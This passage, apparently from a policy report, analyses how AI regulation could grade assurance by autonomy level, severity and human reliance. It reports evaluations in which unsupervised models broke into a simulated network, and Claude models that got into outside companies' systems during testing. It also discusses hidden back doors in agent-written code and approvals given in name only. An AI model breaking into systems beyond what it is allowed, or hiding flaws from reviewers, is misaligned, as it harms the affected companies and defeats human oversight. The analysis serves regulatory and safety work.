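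Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much difference this kind of help makes in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was not a significant difference.

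The result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people finished. By a standard calculation, the trial would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models have improved a great deal since the trial.

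None of this affects the AI level, which would be 1B whether the assistant had made success ten times as likely or had been useless.

#### Driverless cars

Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver, which puts them at Level 3. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's claim that its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

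Waymo's record follows years of testing, so it doesn't show that Level 3 systems need little assurance. The rule has to deal with the risk before anyone has done the assurance work. The figures do show that giving authority back to a person can make a system more dangerous.

The record also covers only the places and conditions in which Waymo operates. California barred the cars from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The restriction did not change the cars' level.

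#### Attacks without an attacker at the keyboard

Cybersecurity provides better evidence that removing people raises risk. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

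The conditions favoured the models. No security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect performance in public deployment, as the institute notes in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Still, an attacker who once needed a skilled person for each attempt could run many agents at once, limited mainly by money. Autonomy then raises the number of harmful acts, which the formula for a single task leaves out, as well as the chance that each one succeeds.

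The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same test every time. Nobody supervised any of the three models, so they all had the same authority but differed in ability. At Level 2A, an expert who approved every command could also do great damage with one of the stronger models.

### Triggers now in use

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

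Engineers usually estimate training compute as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, just under the threshold, and would exceed it with 20 trillion.

Compute is easy to know in advance and does not change once training ends. But it is only loosely linked to risk, since better training methods produce more capable models with the same compute, and the figure is the same for an online shop's chat assistant and its overnight agents. Autonomy matters only in individual cases, when the European Commission decides whether to designate a model that is below the threshold. The Act's criteria for that decision include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

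Providers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they meet these duties. The Code lists autonomy, tool access and human oversight among the sources of risk to consider, but it has no scale of levels. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that, under the Code, a provider must allocate four responsibilities within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A provider has to do this however its customers use the model.

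AI companies' own safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stricter safeguards. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity has two alternative criteria, and both involve autonomy. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets from a high-level goal alone.

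Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and Anthropic's 2025 policy each had a threshold for models that could automate AI research. Feng and colleagues quote an earlier Anthropic policy that associated even "low-level autonomous capabilities" with "significantly higher risk".

In these thresholds, autonomy means the ability to work without help. None of them depends on who approves a model's actions at a particular customer.

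Few rules yet grade an agent's duties by its permissions or by whether people can undo its actions. Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) comes closest. It recommends that organisations consider what an agent can access, how freely it acts and whether its actions are reversible, and that they have people approve high-stakes or irreversible steps. It has no table that converts these assessments into a required amount of evidence.

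| Trigger | Rises with risk? | Measurable before use? | Hard to game? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI level of a deployment | Usually, within one task | Yes, except for who supervises | No | Only if the permissions are locked |
| Training compute | Loosely | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Capability thresholds | Yes, for the harms tested | Yes, at some cost | Partly | Until the model or its tools change |

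### Severity and authority together

Under the US military's safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), engineers start from an identified hazard and classify the software's authority in one of five control categories, from "autonomous" to "no safety impact". They combine that category with the hazard's severity to get a criticality index, which determines how rigorously they must analyse and test the software.

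The categories resemble EASA's levels but depend on whether anyone or anything could still prevent an accident. A display that requires an operator to act immediately is "semi-autonomous", the second-highest category, because an accident may follow if the display is wrong or late. The same display would be Level 1 under EASA's scheme.

A similar table for AI could grade the required assurance from 1 (basic checks) to 5 (the strictest evidence). The grades and the six cases below are illustrative.

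| Possible harm | Level 1: person decides and acts | Level 2: system acts under supervision | Level 3: system acts on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (cheap to put right) | **1** Tool that drafts product descriptions | **1** | **2** Agent that sends meeting reminders |
| Serious (a few deaths or large losses) | **2** | **3** Coding agent that edits a payment system while a programmer watches | **4** Driverless taxi |
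| Extreme (many deaths, or failure of critical services) | **5** Chat assistant that can help make a biological weapon | **5** | **5** Agent that can break into well-defended networks |

In the bottom row, a lower AI level doesn't reduce the grade, because the user may be the source of the harm. EASA can assume that pilots want to land safely, so their authority protects everyone on board. But a user who wants to make a weapon won't use that authority to reject advice that would help. The user's authority does offer some protection against an extreme accident, such as one caused by bad advice to a chemical plant operator, and a regulator could reasonably reduce that grade to 4.

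The six cases form 15 pairs. Ranking by AI level alone orders six pairs correctly, reverses four, fails to separate four, and separates one pair that should have the same grade. It places the meeting reminders above the weapons assistant and equal to the agent that breaks into networks. Ranking by severity alone gets 13 pairs right, failing only to separate the two limited cases from each other and the two serious cases from each other.

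These totals depend on the cases and grades in the table, which give severity more weight. Under any sensible grading, though, the weapons assistant would need at least as much evidence as the reminders.

### Why severity is hard to fix for a general-purpose model

For each phase of flight, engineers ask what would happen if an aircraft function failed or gave a wrong result that nobody noticed. They know the aircraft, the crew's training and the other equipment on board.

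A frontier model has no single function to assess. How severe a failure would be depends on what customers connect the model to, and the developer doesn't know most of those customers. EASA would want the functions a customer doesn't need switched off, but no one can do that cleanly.

Some of the worst harms also involve no failure. If an assistant correctly answers a question about weapons, it has worked as a technical system should, but the answer is dangerous because it is correct. An assessment that covers only the effects of system failures would miss this harm.

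Many customers also use the same model. Suppose an update introduces an error that costs each of 10,000 companies €1,000 on the same day. Each company's assessment would rate its loss as limited, although the losses total €10 million. Aircraft of the same type can share a fault too, but an aviation authority knows where they are and can ground them.

A regulator would probably put every frontier model in the bottom row if it judged severity by the worst thing anyone could do with the model, but it would put almost none there if it judged by the average action, since the vast majority of the actions Anthropic studied were low-risk.

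Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two. Evaluators test each model for a few extreme harms, and the people who deploy it assess how severe any other harm would be in their own use. This is probably the best division available, but it can't cover an extreme harm that nobody thought to test for.

### How far people rely on the output

In its 2026 conference paper, EASA says that assurance should match the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". For tools inside aviation organisations, the assurance needed depends on whether anyone independently verifies the output. Aviation has long treated conventional software the same way. Under the software standard DO-178C, engineers must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates part of their work and nobody verifies its output.

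In the formula for expected damage, reliance corresponds to 1 − *c*, the share of errors that nobody catches. Reliance depends on whether anyone actually checks, which can't be inferred from the AI level because the level indicates whether a person may intervene. For example, people rely almost completely on EASA's climb and descent predictions, even though these are at Level 1A.

The test is particularly useful for code that an AI system wrote. Suppose two teams use the same agent, which makes a serious error in one of every 200 changes, and each team accepts 1,000 changes a month. In one team, a programmer reads every change and a colleague tests it against the original requirements. Together they catch 90% of the errors. The other team skims the changes, runs tests that the agent wrote, and catches 20%.

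The careful team typically lets through one error every two months, while the team that skims lets through four a month. Both teams may approve every command, so their agents could both be at 2A. If the code controls something dangerous, the team that skims needs much stronger evidence about the agent itself.

The tests need to be independent because, if the agent has misunderstood what the programmer wanted, its own tests are likely to contain the same misunderstanding and pass. Tests that people write from the requirements are better and can replace some of the reading. But they will miss a hidden back door that no test triggers, so a person still needs to read the most sensitive code, or at least run a separate tool that checks for such flaws.

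Before an agent is in use, it is hard to know how much a company will rely on it. The company can promise full verification and then do less of it as the agent improves or deadlines approach, without changing any settings. A regulator that gave credit for verification would have to check later whether it was still happening.

The test also works only for accidents. Someone who verifies each step of an assistant's instructions for a weapon will catch its mistakes, which makes them more likely to succeed. Relying less on the assistant makes this person more dangerous, so misuse needs a separate test.

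### Use inside laboratories

An AI laboratory can use a new model in its own research before any customer has access. Rules triggered by a sale would not cover that use. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the EU market. A recital in the Act (part of its explanatory text) excludes purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

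There are reasons to require less assurance for internal use. The users are often experts, and the laboratory can record everything and switch the model off without asking a customer. But the model may also be the laboratory's most capable, and may lack safeguards that customers would get. It can also write code for training or testing later models, where an error could spread to every product. The four incidents in which Claude models got into outside companies' systems happened during evaluations, not customer use.

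On balance, internal use should count like any other use. The AI level can already describe it, because the level depends on the task and how authority is divided, not on whether the system is sold. Agents that run experiments all weekend and send an alert when something breaks are at 3A, like the online shop's overnight agent. Severity can be rated in the same way, and access to the code that trains the next model would be a good reason to rate severity at least serious.

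Some rules have begun to cover this. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. A California law signed the same month requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI applied its cybersecurity threshold to Astra before release, reported that it could not rule out the Critical level, and expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls.

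Outsiders can seldom check such assessments. There is no customer to ask for evidence, so the people responsible for assurance under the Code of Practice may be the only ones who ask for it.

### Approvals in name only

If stricter duties began at Level 3, companies would have a reason to stay below it. Suppose the extra evidence for an unattended agent costs €500,000, and a clerk who approves its actions costs €40,000 a year. The company hires the clerk, who has about 29 seconds for each of the 1,000 requests that arrive in an eight-hour day. The agent's classification drops from 3A to 2A, but the risk hardly changes if the clerk can't follow what the agent is doing.

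Lowering the level can also be a sensible way to reduce risk. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a deliberate design decision, and a rule should reward a company that gives its agent less autonomy. But real and nominal approvals look the same in the agent's settings.

A regulator could give credit only for the share of planted harmful actions that the approver refuses. An approver who caught 5% of them would reduce the expected damage by about 5%, which is too little to justify a lower grade. This testing would cost money, and approvers might learn to recognise the planted actions, so it would make sense to require it only where the possible harm is serious.

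Companies can also game the other triggers, though this takes more effort. A company can stay under a compute threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. It usually judges its own models, so it can interpret a capability threshold generously. Outside tests such as the AI Security Institute's are useful for this reason. A company can also understate a system's stakes, for example by describing a payment system as low-stakes.

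Combining severity with authority limits how far a nominal approval can lower the grade. In the table above, adding one would move an unattended agent that edits a payment system from grade 4 to grade 3. An agent that can break into well-defended networks would stay at grade 5.
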